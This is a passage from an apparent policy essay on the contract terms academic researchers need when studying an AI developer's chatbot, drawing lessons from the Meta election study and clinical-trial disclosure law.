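The developer should have 30 days to ask for the removal of personal data, security flaws and specified trade secrets. If it doesn't reply, the team can publish. The team would mark each removal in the paper, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. The team should also be free to publish the agreement itself, which OpenAI's standard contracts with evaluators didn't allow in 2025. It can cite *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which recommends as much transparency as possible and enough detail for others to replicate an evaluation where feasible.

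A developer's right to approve publication is much worse than a right to remove details. Suppose that ten teams run this study and the chatbot does make false beliefs slightly more common. Six teams detect the effect and four miss it by chance. If the developer blocks the six papers that found the effect, the public will see only the other four, which are honest but falsely reassuring.

The academics should also decide the order of publication, which Meta's researchers influenced in the election study. Holding all the papers until the last one is ready would be hard on junior researchers who need publications. A compromise is to release a table of all the main results first, then publish each paper when it is ready.

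Finally, each side should speak only for itself. Nick Clegg's statement about the election study went further than the academics would have gone. The agreement can't stop a developer from giving its opinion, but it can require the developer to wait until the paper is out, link to the paper, and show the team its statement two days before releasing it, so that the academics have time to prepare a reply.

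The table shows what the team could conclude if the developer refused one clause and accepted the rest.

| Refused clause | What the team could still say | What it couldn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Whether beliefs changed, from its own surveys | Which conversations changed them, until the records arrive |
| Completeness check | What the records it received contain | That participants rarely discussed a subject |
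| List of data | Whatever its own data support | Whether better data existed |
| Log of changes | What a year of this service did to users | Which change to the chatbot mattered |
| Later access | What it found | That others can check it with the same data |
| Order of papers | What each published paper found | That the early papers are typical of the project |
| Limit on review | Only what the developer allows | That it has published everything it found |
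| Separate statements | Its own results in full | That the developer will describe them fairly |

The limit on review is the only clause whose absence would put the answer to the main question at risk. Without the others, the team would know less about why beliefs changed, or readers would have less reason to trust its explanation.

### What a law did for clinical trials

One university has little power to enforce such a contract. Medical researchers had a similar problem, as Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024) explain in *Researcher Access to Social Media Data*. Drug companies used to publish their favourable trials and keep others secret. After several scandals, Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring companies and universities to submit the results of most trials beyond the earliest phase to a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, in a fixed format. Companies may black out trade secrets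 in the description of their methods, but not in the summary results. An AI developer could accept the same rule for its own studies.

Industry groups warned that the law would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation, and one threatened to sue. No company or industry group has sued the agencies over the rules, and Morten and colleagues find no real harm to privacy or innovation. About 25,000 sets of results are on the website but not in the medical literature.

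Enforcement has been weak. The law allows fines of over $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results, but by early 2024 regulators hadn't imposed any. Only about 78% of the trials required to report had done so, many of them late. Congress had given the two responsible agencies no extra money for the work. Yet when the FDA, the US drug regulator, sent a few dozen short warning letters, more than 90% of the recipients supplied the missing data, typically within weeks.

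This suggests that the invented team's agreement should require a public notice to be issued automatically if the data are late. The notice would cost almost nothing and might work better than a fine that nobody collects. But it would put less pressure on a company than the FDA's letters did, because they came from a regulator that could impose fines and that decides which drugs companies may sell.

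The law doesn't cover individual patients' records, which are the closest equivalent to chat logs. Some archives, such as the US National Institutes of Health's BioLINCC, share these records with vetted researchers. BioLINCC's users must protect the data, avoid trying to identify patients, publish their findings, and then destroy their copies. The archive keeps the original, so others can repeat the work. By 2016, researchers had published more than 250 articles using its data, and Morten and colleagues know of no reported misuse.

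Canada's drug regulator shows trade secrets to selected researchers if their work is non-commercial and serves public health. In 2018 a Canadian court upheld one researcher's right to see such data and publish an analysis. AI developers rely heavily on trade secrecy when they refuse access, so this may be the most useful precedent for evaluators.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. Trial datasets are smaller and more standardised than chat logs, and trial patients have given much more careful consent than most app users. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug, but an AI developer can choose not to study its users' beliefs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to publish internal research could discourage companies from doing it. They suggest that companies should at least have to disclose which experiments they run.

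### Intermediaries, journals and money

In the Instagram pilot, the Center for Open Science acts as an intermediary between Meta and the academics. It runs the selection, and an academic board reviews the proposals. Meta doesn't learn who the researchers are or what they expect to find while it considers their data requests. Using an intermediary fixes one weakness of the election study, whose academics all had links to an earlier Facebook partnership. No results seem to be public yet, so it is too early to say whether the pilot produces better research.

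But the intermediary can't make Meta share more. The guide rules out users' posts, demographic information and anything Meta has inferred about people. Researchers get at most 30 days of data each time a participant consents, and must find their own funding and participants. An intermediary has more power if it holds the data itself, as Yale University's YODA project does with clinical trials. Johnson & Johnson voluntarily shared data from 200 trials through YODA between 2014 and 2018, which led to at least a dozen publications. YODA still requires researchers to show the company their findings before publishing.

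Journals could act without a new law. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that journals routinely waive ethics approval for experiments by companies, and call for an independent board to approve any such study before a journal publishes it. If companies also had to register their experiments, outsiders could see how many they never publish. These requirements would work only for companies that want to publish in journals.

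They also proposed that journals audit past papers for undisclosed ties to companies, with penalties up to retraction. In January 2026, Bak-Coleman and colleagues published their own audit, which showed that journals could do this with public records. They called for corrections but didn't release the names behind their figures, so journals would have to repeat much of the work to find the affected papers.

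Other proposals would reduce researchers' financial dependence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would have to please a particular client. The AI Safety Fund, which an independent nonprofit initially ran, is a small precedent. But companies could stop contributing to a voluntary fund, and money doesn't give assessors access to a model.

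Public money would avoid that dependence, but there isn't much of it. After workshops with more than 120 experts, *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025) estimates that standard legal documents would cost $25,000 to $75,000, and work on safe harbors and a legal defence fund $75,000 to $200,000. *The Case for Supporting Social Media Data Access* (Scott, 2025) puts the cost of shared infrastructure for social media data at tens of millions of dollars a year, at a time when the US government has cut its support and many foundations are moving from social media to AI. Standard legal documents are therefore the easiest place to start, and universities could adapt them for AI research.

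Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) proposes a minimum standard for access to public platform data, including widely seen posts and the accounts of politicians, other prominent people and businesses. Platforms would offer a regular data service and answer special requests, and researchers could collect data themselves to check what the platforms supply. The invented team's recording program serves the same purpose. The framework would help the team very little, because most conversations with a chatbot are private.

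### When to accept less

One objection to strict terms is that the developer will refuse them or choose a less demanding team. The election study failed several of its own observer's tests for independence, yet it produced evidence that nobody could have obtained from outside the company. If the academics had insisted on holding the raw data, the feed experiments might not have happened.

Academics have good reason to compromise on some terms, but each compromise makes it easier for the next company to offer the same terms. Universities would have more bargaining power if they all used the same minimum contract. Journals could support them by refusing studies that a company had the power to block. Medical journals have helped in a similar way by encouraging researchers to commit to sharing patients' records with names removed.

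A team can judge an offer of limited data by writing down what it would conclude from each possible result and asking whether the missing data could overturn those conclusions. The Instagram pilot includes records of when people used the app and received notifications. A lab could use them to study whether teenagers who are online late at night sleep worse, without knowing what they were looking at. A study of whether diet posts harm teenagers would fail the test, because the lab wouldn't know who had seen the posts.

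If the developer offers only monthly message counts, the hypothetical team should accept, since it could use them to check whether people used their subscriptions. The team should decline conversations that the developer has picked. Readers might take a reassuring analysis of them as evidence about all conversations, and the team would have no way to correct that impression.

Refusal is also better when the developer wants to approve the paper or keep the terms secret, or when the team could answer the question nearly as well by itself. Waiting for a developer can also hurt a team, as it hurt the scholars who built their projects around Facebook's promised dataset. If the talks fail, the team can publish the terms it asked for and the developer's answers, unless it signed a confidentiality agreement before the talks began. Before signing one, it should negotiate an exception that allows this.
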